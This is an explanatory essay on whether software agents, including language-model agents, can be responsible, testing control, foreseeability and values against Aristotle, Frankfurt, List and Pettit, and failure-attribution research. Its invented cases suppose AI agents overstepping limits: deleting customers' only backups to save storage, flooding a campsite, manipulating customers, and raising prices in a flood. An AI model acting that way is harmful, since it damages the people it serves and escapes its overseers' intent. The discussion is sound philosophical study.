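# Can a software agent bear responsibility? Control, foreseeability and values as the tests

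## What it means to call a software agent responsible

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Such programs drive cars, trade shares and write other programs. When one of them does harm, people look for somebody to hold responsible, and since at least the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether the program itself could ever be responsible. Nobody seriously denies that a program can cause damage, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers agree that present computers are not moral agents in the sense that would make them morally responsible.

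Responsibility can mean something between causing harm and deserving blame for it. In 2020 Giovanni Sileno, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues proposed a test for this middle ground, which they call agentive responsibility. An agent has this responsibility if it can control its behaviour, foresee the outcomes and assess them against some set of values. The test covers only one of several senses of "responsible", so anyone judging a case should first settle which sense is at issue.

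### The kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, regardless of what one knew or wanted. A gust of wind that slams a door and cracks the glass is causally responsible for the crack, but it isn't morally responsible, because moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. A man who reads his sister's diary is morally responsible and deserves her anger. Legal responsibility is answerability under a body of law. It can differ from moral responsibility, as when a driver owes a fine for overstaying in a parking space, though no one would think worse of her for it. Accountability is the duty and the ability to give reasons for an action. The treasurer of a tennis club has to explain missing money to the members even if somebody else spent it. Liability is bearing the consequences of a failure, such as paying damages or taking a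 penalty. For example, an owner whose dog bites the postman has to pay the medical bill.

Everyday speech does not distinguish these senses of responsibility. *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) uses the business corporation to separate some of them. Auditors check the firm's procedures against the rules to make violations less likely, and accountants keep the records that a later investigation will need. If an employee still breaks the law, the corporation (sometimes its executives) takes the legal consequences. Acting, explaining the act and bearing its legal consequences therefore fall to different parties, and a program could in principle hold one of these roles and none of the others.

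Liability is the easiest to misread. The law sometimes imposes it strictly, meaning without proof of fault, and then a finding that somebody must pay is little evidence of who controlled or foresaw the harm. Liability is also a convention that lawmakers can extend. In 1985 the philosopher J. W. Snapper proposed an arrangement like malpractice insurance that would let courts hold computers responsible in civil but not criminal cases, without requiring the computers to understand what they did. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the insurance would pay the damages, and rising premiums would push people to improve the system.

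The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's notion of capacity-responsibility is closer to the 2020 test. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has capacity-responsibility if she can understand the conduct that the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of those norms, and control her conduct accordingly. Hart's notion distinguishes being innocent on a particular occasion from being something that can be neither innocent nor guilty. For example, a careful driver who hits a deer is innocent, while the deer is neither innocent nor guilty. Sceptics about machine responsibility think a program is like the deer in this respect.

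### Performance, outcome and policy

The same action can be described at several levels. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" describes a movement, "Brutus killed Caesar" a result, and "Brutus murdered Caesar" a purpose. Sileno and Zurek build on this old example from linguistics. They assign responsibility to whoever determines that an action occurs, so they divide it by the level at which the action is described. Operational responsibility concerns the performance, tactical responsibility the outcome, and strategic responsibility the policy behind both.

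Suppose a company lets a program manage its servers and tells it to keep storage costs down. The program issues a command to delete some old files, which turn out to be the customers' only backups. Months earlier, the managers had decided that the program could delete things without asking anyone. Responsibility for issuing the command is operational, responsibility for the loss of the backups is tactical, and responsibility for the managers' decision is strategic. The question "who was responsible?" therefore has three defensible answers.

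Sileno and Zurek hold that machines can carry the lower levels of responsibility and accountability. They think people should say so when it makes sense, because developers who treat a program as a mere hammer lose the means to improve it. The policy and all liability, which for them includes taking the blame, always remain with people. They compare this to an owner who trains a dog to attack trespassers. If the gate is open one day and the dog kills a passer-by, the dog's actions caused the death and the owner is fully liable.

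This is a position paper, so its claim about liability is only as good as its premises. One premise is that blame can achieve its purpose only with an agent that is somehow susceptible to it. That seems to rule out blaming a hammer, but it less obviously rules out blaming programs that learn from numerical rewards and penalties, which the paper describes as very simplified versions of pleasure and pain. A defender of machine liability would start with such programs, and would then have to show that a penalty score has anything to do with being blamed.

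### What counts as a software agent

Agency comes in degrees, and a program can have much of one capacity while lacking another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities: representing the environment and one's own options, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself over time, learning from results that differ from expectation, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. A motion-activated light switch has almost none of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room by moving around it, checks for dust and turns itself on has enough of them to qualify as a modest agent. A program that only sorts photographs into categories usually does not qualify, since it takes no other action.

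The simplest software agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as moving a message to the spam folder if it contains certain words. Other designs give the program explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A hospital delivery robot of this kind might store the belief that the lift is out of order and the desire to get a blood sample to the laboratory by noon. After comparing routes, it adopts the intention to take the ramp. If it finds the ramp blocked, it updates its beliefs and chooses again. Because an engineer can read each of these states, Sileno and Zurek call such systems intentional by design and say that one can explain their decisions transparently. They also warn that a system can exhibit a mental state without having one.

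A language-model agent has no such list. Its choices come from a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Other software gives the model a task and a description of tools it can use, such as a browser or a code runner. The model produces text that names an action, the software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task ends or somebody stops it. Nobody entered the agent's beliefs and aims as separate items, so an investigator has to infer them from what it did and the text it produced along the way. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton find that people still mostly specify the end goals of such agents, and that the agents' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. That fits the idea that policy stays with people, though a badly chosen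 sub-goal, such as deleting the backups, can do as much damage as a bad goal.

Engineers call many of these systems autonomous, which is misleading because the word means something different in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy in computer science tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods with no human in the loop. In moral philosophy it means acting on thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own, with the capacity to control one's behaviour. A car that crosses a city without a driver is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but this doesn't show that it is autonomous in the philosopher's. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses a third sense, in which autonomy means starting actions unprompted. Crook therefore rates a video recommender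 high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, since it picks videos without supervision but does nothing until a user arrives.

Controllability is how far other people could have stopped or steered a software agent. Calling the agent responsible does not settle how controllable it was, and controllability is a poor guide to whether it is responsible. A restaurant manager can send a cook home at any moment, but the cook is still responsible for the soup. A runaway lorry is not responsible for anything, even though no one can stop it.

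### Moral agents, moral patients and Aristotle's two conditions

A moral agent can do wrong, and a moral patient can be wronged. Most adults are both, while an infant is only a patient. Sileno and Zurek tie patiency to suffering that observers find unacceptable, and they note that people usually don't regard artificial agents as patients because they lack pain or an instinct of self-preservation. A judge can mostly set aside a program's welfare when considering whether it is responsible. Welfare does matter to the question of punishment, because some critics of machine responsibility argue that something that cannot suffer cannot be punished, so holding it responsible makes no sense.

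The classic account of when a person is responsible comes from book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argues that praise and blame go to voluntary actions, and that an action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. Responsibility therefore has two conditions, control and knowledge, and lacking either can excuse someone. A person carried off by the wind lacks control, while a person who sets off a catapult when meaning only to show how it works lacks knowledge. Ignorance does not always excuse, though. Aristotle observes that lawgivers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves, for instance by getting drunk. The idea that people answer for what they ought to have known has remained in ethics and law ever since. Modern accounts keep both conditions, and many add that the person must have been free to choose.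 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this probably the most important condition and one of the most contested.

### How the question reached computing

In 1985 the journal *Metaphilosophy* printed two opposing papers on computers and responsibility back to back. Snapper, who proposed the insurance scheme, granted that computers were capable of deliberate choice but denied that they could take the right attitude towards their choices afterwards, such as regret. He concluded on Aristotelian grounds that those choices were not voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel argued that a computer can have intentionality, meaning states that are about something, as a belief is about the weather. Its decisions can therefore be intentional, and it could then be responsible for them. Bechtel held that people would still "bear responsibility for preparing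 these systems to take responsibility".

Bechtel had adapted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour one can predict and explain by crediting it with beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. Dennett (1997), in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, applied the idea to HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The chapter, which MIT Press excerpted as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), starts with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Its designers did not find the winning moves. Deep Blue captured a pawn while its own king was under attack, which one of its designers would never have dared to consider. Dennett argues that Deep Blue therefore deserves the credit for winning, much as Kasparov, rather than his teachers,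 deserves the credit for his own wins.

This argument is good on who made the decision but weaker on blame, as Dennett acknowledges, because a machine whose whole world is a chessboard has no opportunity to do wrong. Full moral responsibility would require higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and Deep Blue showed little sign of those. It could not discuss or criticise its own way of playing. HAL apparently could, and Dennett finds it telling that one can seriously ask whether HAL was insane, brainwashed or under duress, since such excuses make sense only for a candidate for responsibility. Language-model agents produce fluent commentary on their own plans. It is harder to say whether they have beliefs about their own beliefs, and fluency alone does not show that they do.

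*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) separates being a source of moral action from being responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders proposed this because they worried that no human could be found to answer for some software, a problem that Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in the same year. They define an agent as something that responds to its environment, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it, whether or not it has free will or mental states. A search-and-rescue dog does good in this sense, and people correct a dog that does harm without holding it morally responsible. They can likewise modify or delete a harmful program. Floridi and Sanders call such an agent "accountable", using the word more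 loosely than when it means having a duty to give reasons.

In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. Donald Michie's matchbox machine of 1961 is an example. It played noughts and crosses by drawing coloured beads from boxes, one box for each position. After a defeat Michie removed the beads that had led to it, and after a win he added more of the colours that had been drawn, until the machine stopped losing. Someone who watches only the games sees a player that changes its strategy, while someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions sees a fixed procedure for moving beads rather than an agent.

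Critics objected to this dependence on the viewer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply from 2008, contrasts the user's view with the designer's and considers an agent that runs on a table of instructions it cannot modify. In the designer's view, such an agent is clearly different from a human being and is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Deborah Johnson had objected in 2006 that talk of artificial moral agents draws attention away from the people who build and use them. Both objections are stronger against programs with fixed rules than against programs that rewrite their own, because the designer of a self-modifying program may be nearly as surprised as the user by what it does next.

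## The three conditions and the case for each

The disputes of the 1980s and after were mostly about whether a program could be a moral agent. Sileno, Boer and colleagues, in *Like Circles in the Water*, put that question aside. Their test for agentive responsibility has three requirements:

1. It can control its behaviour.
2. It can foresee the outcomes associated with that behaviour.
3. It can assess the impact of those outcomes according to a preferential or value structure.

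A value structure ranks or weights outcomes as better or worse and includes any prohibitions. A parcel company's routing program has a simple one if it ranks early deliveries above late ones and never sends a van through a pedestrian zone.

Sileno and colleagues describe this list as the more conservative course. They were writing about the design of systems that process people's data. Designers need properties that they can build and inspect, and nobody knows how to inspect a program for free will. Sileno and Zurek later wrote that they didn't need to take a position on whether humans can act outside the chain of causes, and that artificial systems can reproduce control, foresight and evaluation at least to some extent. They associate these three abilities with a weaker form of moral agency. They also consider all three necessary for moral agency, though having them may not be enough to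 make a program a moral agent.

The three conditions are abilities, so an agent can meet them without having used those abilities. A program that could have predicted a data leak but skipped the prediction to save time still meets the foreseeability condition. The conditions also leave out causation, which Sileno and colleagues discuss separately. Anyone judging a case has to establish causation first, because an agent with all three abilities may have had nothing to do with the harm.

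### Role and context

According to Sileno and colleagues, none of the three abilities can be absolute, and how much of each to expect depends on the agent's role. They compare a module dedicated to one task to an expert and a general-purpose module to a layperson, and they expect better control and foresight from the expert. (They use "controllability" to mean the agent's own control over what it does.) Suppose a bank's fraud-detection program and a general chatbot both miss the same forged payment when checking an account. The fraud-detection program bears more responsibility because finding forged payments is its only job.

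The abilities also depend on context, which observers may describe differently. The developer of a translation program may see it as a tool for translating sentences, while a pharmacist who uses it for medicine leaflets sees it as part of how patients learn their dose. If the program leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish leaflet, where it means eleven, the pharmacist will expect the program to have foreseen an overdose, but the developer may not. Sileno and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between such descriptions. A judge therefore has to state the agent's role and context before testing its abilities, or two judges may reach opposite verdicts on the same facts.

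### Responsibility as a way of finding faults

People can ask which part of a system was responsible without wanting to blame it. Sileno and colleagues argue that attributing responsibility is a way to locate failures in a system whose parts act autonomously, and that nobody can repair a failure without first locating it. They compare this to the software design rule that each module should do one job. If only one module calculates sales tax, a programmer who sees a wrong tax figure knows where to look.

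Engineers who build teams of language-model agents now do something similar, which they call failure attribution. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, describes it as using the full record of a run to identify the responsible agents and the critical steps, so that developers know where to make corrections. *DCFA* (2026) presents one such method, which looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, because that is the most useful place to make a repair.

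These engineers also take roles into account. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for failure attribution, gives an example in which one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it. The benchmark's rules attribute the failure to the second agent because the team could still have recovered until then. *CoLFA* (2026) adds that the task requirements and the available information can differ from step to step, so investigators should assess each step in its own context.

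A failure cannot always be traced to a single step or agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows that a failed run may contain several steps by different agents, and that getting any one of them right would have prevented the failure. Choosing the earliest is then a convention. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and warns that a chain of responsibility among many AI agents may have no unique end. It proposes specifying in advance, in enough detail, what each agent promises to do.

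The repair argument supports looking for the part that failed, but on its own it doesn't support the three conditions. An electrician can find and replace a frayed cable without considering control, foresight or values. The conditions become useful when the faulty part is an agent, because they indicate what kind of repair it needs. An agent that lacked control needs different permissions or a way to refuse a command. If it lacked foresight, it needs better data or predictions. If it could not tell a good outcome from a bad one, somebody has to change what it values, because more data will not help.

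### Taking the conditions away one at a time

In this example, a program runs the gates of a reservoir. One night it opens them, and the water floods a campsite downstream. The program contributed to the flood, so it is causally responsible in every version below.

In the first case, the program lacks control. It predicts the flood, and its value structure ranks a flooded campsite among the worst outcomes, but its code makes it carry out every order from the control room. When an engineer orders the gates open, the program opens them. Its prediction and ranking have no effect on what it does, and improving either would not prevent the flood. A human gatekeeper could have refused the same order, so "I was told to" is a weaker excuse for him than for the program.

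*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) makes a similar point about language models. A model can produce the sentence "action A is better than action B" without being able to carry out either action, so being able to represent moral judgements does not give it control over what it judges. Dai was writing mainly about systems that answer in text. A language-model agent that can run code can often carry out action A itself, so lack of control excuses fewer systems than it did.

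In this version of the case, the program has full discretion over the gates but lacks foresight. It still ranks a flooded campsite among the worst outcomes, but its map dates from before the campsite opened, so it releases the water to protect the dam. With a newer map, it would have waited until morning. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives two human parallels. A hotel guest turns on a light and causes a short circuit, and a train hits a car that was crossing the tracks illegally. Neither the guest nor the train's conductor seems responsible, and the usual explanation is that they could not have known. The hotel case isolates the role of foresight better, because the conductor might have been unable to stop in time even if he had known.

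In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List limits this excuse, much as Aristotle did, to agents that are not at fault for their ignorance, such as people who have been brainwashed or cut off from information. If the reservoir program could have checked a public register of campsites and did not, its ignorance is a weaker excuse.

In the final case, the program has foresight again but ranks only water levels. It needs some ranking, because a program that ranked nothing would have no reason to open the gates at one hour rather than another and would hardly count as a software agent. The program chooses when to open the gates and correctly predicts that water will cover the tents while people are asleep in them, but a more accurate prediction of the campers' fate would not change what it does.

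The case for the values condition is the most open to dispute. Sileno and colleagues argue that blame and praise make no sense for morally irrelevant outcomes, so moral responsibility presupposes a value structure, and they criticise some analytical work for neglecting this. But their argument shows only that somebody must rank the outcomes, and that could be whoever is judging the agent. Sileno and Zurek themselves place the moral relevance of an action in the mind of the observer. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* sets out a rival list of conditions that does not include values: the agent had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Because the paper deliberately leaves some other conditions aside, it does not show that values are unnecessary, only that one can state a coherent test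 without them.

A better reason to require values in the agent itself is that a prediction of harm can count against an action only if the agent ranks outcomes. Without a ranking, the agent cannot assess risk, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it is. One objection is that most people would blame a human gatekeeper more if he watched the tents fill with water and did not care. A defender of the value condition can answer that the gatekeeper was able to weigh the campers' lives and failed to do so, whereas the program never had that ability. I think this answer works for a program that cannot represent harm to people as bad, but it is less convincing for one that could represent the harm and gave it a weight of zero.

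### Why more control calls for more foresight

Whoever let a program that ranks only water levels operate the gates gave it a great deal of control and very limited values. Sileno and Zurek object to this kind of mismatch in general. They argue that the more an entity can do, the better it needs to predict the effects, and the more it needs an adequate value structure. One of their two fictional examples is a robotic soldier like the one in the *Terminator* films, which has better control and foresight than a human but whose values set few limits on what it does. The other, the paperclip maximiser, is a superintelligent machine from a well-known thought experiment. It is worse, because it has a single goal and uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. They conclude that people had better not increase a machine's control or foresight at all if they cannot guarantee that its values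 are adequate.

The argument relies on imagined machines and loose comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change, so it is a design principle without experimental support. It also sets a stricter requirement than the 2020 test. The paperclip maximiser controls what it does, foresees the results and ranks them by the number of paperclips, so it passes that test despite its terrible values. A judge should therefore decide separately whether an agent had a value structure and whether that structure was adequate for the agent's power.

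Foresight can also increase control. Sileno and Zurek note that an agent that predicts better can also act indirectly, including by manipulation. For example, a sales program that learns to predict which customers will give in after a third reminder gains some control over those customers, even if its developers only meant to improve its forecasts.

### List and Pettit's conditions for groups

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit had already written a similar test for organisations, when they considered whether a group can be responsible for what it does, over and above its members. Dai quotes their three conditions, which List and Pettit consider necessary and sufficient for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a normatively significant choice, meaning one that could involve doing something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding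 and the evidence to make normative judgements about its options. It must also have the control needed to choose between them. A carmaker deciding whether to cheat on an emissions test can meet all three, since cheating is wrong, its staff and procedures can establish this, and nothing prevents the company from complying.

The two tests line up as follows.

| Agentive responsibility | *Group Agency* |
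|---|---|
| Control over its behaviour | The control required to choose between the options |
| Ability to foresee outcomes | Access to the evidence that normative judgements require |
| Ability to assess outcomes against a preferential or value structure | The understanding that normative judgements require |
| No counterpart | A normatively significant choice |

Control matches almost exactly. Foresight matches in part, because the evidence for a normative judgement includes facts about the present as well as predictions. For example, a hospital that wants to share a patient's records needs to know whether the patient has agreed, which it can't learn from a forecast. In his 2021 paper, List makes knowledge a separate condition from control and moral agency, which brings his conditions closer to the test for agentive responsibility.

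The requirement that a choice be significant concerns the situation, not the agent's abilities. Dai gives the example of a robot arm that uses a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, to move a bowl to the sink. It is unclear whether the arm faces a normatively significant choice, but it could still pass the test for agentive responsibility if it controls its movements, predicts where the bowl will end up and prefers the sink to the floor. The arm would then be responsible for the bowl being in the sink. That conclusion is harmless, but it means a judge has to decide separately whether an outcome matters enough to investigate.

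The accounts differ most on values. Sileno and colleagues accept any preferential structure, and a navigation program that ranks routes by minutes has one. List and Pettit require normative judgements, and the navigation program makes none about which routes are permissible. List adds that the agent must be able to respond appropriately to its judgements. He holds that animals fail this requirement even though they pursue goals, and that well-organised companies can meet it through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet it too, although he grants that the first generation of such systems does not come close. Evidence that a program has agentive responsibility is therefore not enough to show that it is fit to be held responsible in List and Pettit's sense, which also requires that it can judge right and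 wrong.

Logicians use the word "agentive" more narrowly. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) follows earlier work by Lorini and others in which an agent has agentive responsibility for an outcome if it contributed to the outcome and knew that its actions could or would lead there. This definition requires no value structure. The reservoir program foresaw the flood but ranked only water levels, so it is agentively responsible for the flood, although under the three-part test it has no values by which to assess the harm to the campers. Parker and colleagues regard agentive responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

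### A routing decision

In an invented case that illustrates the three conditions, a network operator's software agent has to send a clinic's patient records across the internet. The clinic has told it to take the "fastest path inside the EU", the kind of instruction users could give under a proposal by network researchers for a "responsible Internet".

An instruction like this gives the agent some of the clinic's preferences. But Sileno and colleagues point out that users seldom have the specialised knowledge needed to judge properly. The clinic's receptionist, for example, is unlikely to know which networks have leaked data before. Sileno and colleagues argue that each agent should in principle assess its own and other agents' conduct, using the users' policies, the applicable norms, and what people know about relevant scenarios and how often they occur.

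The agent can choose between path A and path B, which both stay inside the EU. Path A is faster, but it has a 2% chance of a leak, compared with 0.1% on path B. A leak would cost 1,000 units, and the delay on path B would cost 5 units. The clinic's instruction covers speed and location but not leaks.

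## Checking whether the agent controls what it does

The clinic tells the network operator's agent to send the patient records over the fastest path inside the EU. The agent uses path A, which is faster than path B but leaks more often. The clinic controlled the agent in the sense that the agent followed its instruction. Whether the agent controlled its own conduct is a separate question, though people use the word "control" for both. Engineers have an exact test for controllability, which concerns what outsiders can make a system do. There is no exact test for an agent's control over its own conduct, but philosophers have long debated when people can help what they do, and we can draw some workable checks from that debate.

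### The engineer's test

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the standard definition of controllability around 1960. A system has a state, which is a list of numbers describing it at a given moment, and an input, which somebody outside chooses. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time.

For simple systems nobody has to try out the inputs. Suppose the state x changes at each step by the rule

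x(next) = A·x + B·u

where the matrix A describes how the state develops if left alone, u is the input, and B describes where the input enters. If the state has n numbers, an engineer writes B, A·B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹·B side by side as the columns of a new matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are independent of one another. For a state of two numbers and a single input, B and A·B are enough, and the rank is 2 if the determinant is not zero.

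For an electric motor without friction, the state is the shaft's angle and speed. Each second, the speed adds to the angle and the operator's push adds to the speed, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1). The product A·B is the column (1, 1). The matrix with columns B and A·B has determinant 0×1 − 1×1 = −1, so its rank is 2 and the motor passes the test. The operator can turn the shaft from rest at angle 0 to an angle of 10 and stop it there by pushing by 10 in the first second and by −10 in the next.

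Suppose two such motors are wired to a single dial that adds the same amount to both speeds, and the state is the two speeds. Neither speed changes without input from the dial, so B and A·B are both (1, 1). The matrix with these two columns has determinant 1×1 − 1×1 = 0 and rank 1, so the pair fails the test. The operator can speed up both motors or slow both down but can never change the difference between their speeds, so two motors at rest will never reach speeds of 5 and 3.

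The single motor is fully controllable, but it isn't responsible for anything. If it drives a hoist that drops its load, nobody asks whether the motor should have acted differently. Being less controllable doesn't make the coupled motors any more responsible.

No one has usable A and B matrices for a language-model agent, so people judge its controllability by cruder signs, such as whether it follows instructions and whether they can withdraw its permissions or stop it. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum uses the term "regulation" for the most tightly controlled arrangement, in which an agent's surroundings make deviation impossible. Her example in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017) is smart highways on which the road infrastructure controls the vehicles, so the vehicles never have a moral decision to make. If one of them hits a barrier, investigators should check the road's settings first.

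### Controllability in place of responsibility

Some network researchers have deliberately built on controllability instead of responsibility. In *A Responsible Internet to Increase Trust in the Digital World*, Hesselman, Grosso and colleagues (2020) object that the Internet is a black box to the organisations that depend on it. For example, a power company that sends commands to switches at remote stations mostly doesn't know which network operators carry them and has little say in the choice.

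Hesselman and colleagues started from Dignum's three principles for AI: accountability, responsibility and transparency. By responsibility, Dignum meant a clear chain linking a system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it. Hesselman and colleagues replaced responsibility with controllability and added usability. In their design, users can ask for a description of the operators on a path, including their jurisdictions, equipment and the security incidents they have handled. Users can then specify how operators should treat their data. The power company, for instance, could request another path if it learned that an operator's equipment might contain a back door. Over longer periods, a governing body sets the norms for operators, and audits check that they comply. According to Waag, a project called CATRIN is working on the idea.

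This design is reasonable for its purpose, since a power company cares more about its commands arriving safely than about assigning blame. Sileno and colleagues accept that controllability draws attention to the structure needed to bring about lawful outcomes and prevent unlawful ones. They object that it leaves out foresight and evaluation, and that users seldom know enough to make up for this.

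Hesselman and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about knowledge. They expected most users not to be network experts, and they wanted the descriptions to be simple and machine-readable so automated tools could interpret them. Under their scheme, the clinic could have found out that an operator on path A had a record of leaks, but only if it had thought to ask.

In the routing example, the agent perfectly obeys a lawful instruction, at twenty times the risk of a leak on path B. Nothing has gone wrong by the standard of controllability. Finer controls would have let the clinic exclude leaky operators, and the agent would have obeyed that instruction just as faithfully. But even the best controls show only how well the agent follows instructions.

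### Could it have done otherwise?

People who want to escape blame often say they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse to the principle that someone is responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. Most philosophers took this principle for granted until about fifty years before the article appeared. Ordinary judgements support it, since people blame a boy who steals another boy's lunch but stop blaming him when they learn that somebody brainwashed him into it. It also seems unfair to blame anyone for what was unavoidable.

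An agent may be unable to do something even if the action is conceivable. A skydiver who has jumped cannot float in mid-air, though the idea involves no contradiction. Likewise, a program whose account lacks permission to cancel payments cannot cancel one, even if a slightly different program could. People can also be wrong about what they are able to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred is wrongly sure that he can resist a cigarette, and his sister Fanny is wrongly sure that she can't. If a language-model agent writes "I had no alternative" in its log, an investigator should give that sentence no more weight than Fred's or Fanny's opinion and check the agent's permissions.

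What an agent could have done also depends on which facts we hold fixed. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger could have refused, in the sense that he controlled his own arm, but arguably couldn't have, given that he valued his life far more than his money. Similarly, path B was available to the routing agent if we hold only its permissions fixed, but not if we also hold the clinic's instruction fixed. A judge has to specify which facts are fixed before saying that an agent had no choice.

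If determinism excluded alternatives, the principle would rule out responsibility for the many software agents that are deterministic. It would also threaten human responsibility. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer, 1982) explains that an opponent of free will can argue that if earlier causes determine everything, nobody could ever have done otherwise, and so nobody is responsible for anything.

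In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise is false. He imagines that a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and he will step in, by threat, hypnosis or interference with Jones's brain, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt argues that this is because Jones's lack of alternatives played no part in why he acted.

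Frankfurt remarks that a machine could take Black's place, and this arrangement is quite ordinary in software. Suppose an online shop's pricing agent doubles the price of bottled water during a flood. The shop also runs a second program that would have doubled the price if the agent had not, but according to the log, it never acted. The agent still raised the price, even though the price would have risen anyway. Frankfurt admits that it can be very hard to know which of two sufficient motives led a person to act, but with software we can often settle the question by checking the log to see which program issued the command.

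Defenders of the principle reply with the "flicker of freedom" argument, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes. Black must detect some early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, perhaps a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign, so he had a slight alternative after all. But the sign is an odd basis for responsibility, since Jones had no idea that his hesitation would matter. David Widerker and Robert Kane raised other objections, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) presents a new example designed to withstand them. Some philosophers who believe that responsibility is compatible with determinism also criticize Frankfurt's argument. One of them, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, holds that anyone whom Frankfurt persuades has accepted a bad argument.

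People can usually judge a software agent without settling this dispute. They should be wary of the excuse "it would have happened anyway" and ask whether the agent acted as it did because it had no other options.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed Frankfurt's idea into a positive account in a 1998 book. They distinguish regulative control, the power to do one thing or another, from guidance control, which an agent can have without any alternative. An agent has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that actually produced it, such as deliberation or habit, is the agent's own and responds to reasons. Black is not part of Jones's mechanism, so his presence doesn't affect whether Jones had guidance control.

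Responding to reasons involves recognising them and acting on them, and Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising them. The agent must recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, including some moral ones. The mechanism that produced the action need only be able to act on some sufficient reason to do otherwise. A man who knows he shouldn't drive home after five beers, but does so anyway, has guidance control if he would have left the car at the pub on seeing a police officer outside. A sleepwalker who drives does not have guidance control.

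Guidance control, in Fischer and Ravizza's full sense, requires more than the control of behaviour in the three-part test. A routing agent that responds to speed and price but to no moral consideration may control its behaviour but lacks guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which is hard to apply to software. For people, they tie this ownership to a history in which someone comes to see himself as a fair target of praise and blame, so one could object that developers manufactured a software agent's whole history. A judge can start with the less demanding question of whether the harmful command came from the program's normal decision process or from an intruder who had taken over its account.

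### Three checks on the routing agent

A judge can start by using the agent's permissions, its tools and the time available to work out which options it actually had. Perhaps it could have taken path B, held the records back or asked the clinic a question. If its code could only pick the fastest permitted path, it had none of these options and fails the control condition.

Having several options is not enough to make an agent responsible. Dignum's paper also considers a system that picks an action at random when it faces a moral dilemma. It has no reason to take one option over another, and Dignum concludes that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible for such a system.

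The judge should therefore find out whether the choice changes when the reasons change. Investigators can often test this by restoring a program to its state before the decision and running it again with one fact altered, which they can seldom do with people. Suppose they tell the routing agent that path A leaked patient records yesterday. If it switches to path B or asks the clinic for advice, its choice responds to a reason. They should also change something that ought to make no difference, such as a patient's surname. Because language-model agents usually choose partly at random, a single run proves little. If an agent took path A in 47 of 50 runs without the warning, 6 of 50 with it and 46 of 50 with only the surname changed, that would be good evidence of control. If the agent took path A in 40 of 50 runs after the warning was mildly reworded, it would seem to have been responding to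 the warning's wording rather than to the leak.

Finally, the judge needs to know whether the outcome depended on the agent's choice. If another program had already sent a copy of the same records over path A, and that copy leaked, choosing path B would not have prevented the harm. Frankfurt's example shows that it would be a mistake to reason the same way about a program that merely stood ready to send a copy, because only a program that actually sent one changes who exposed the records.

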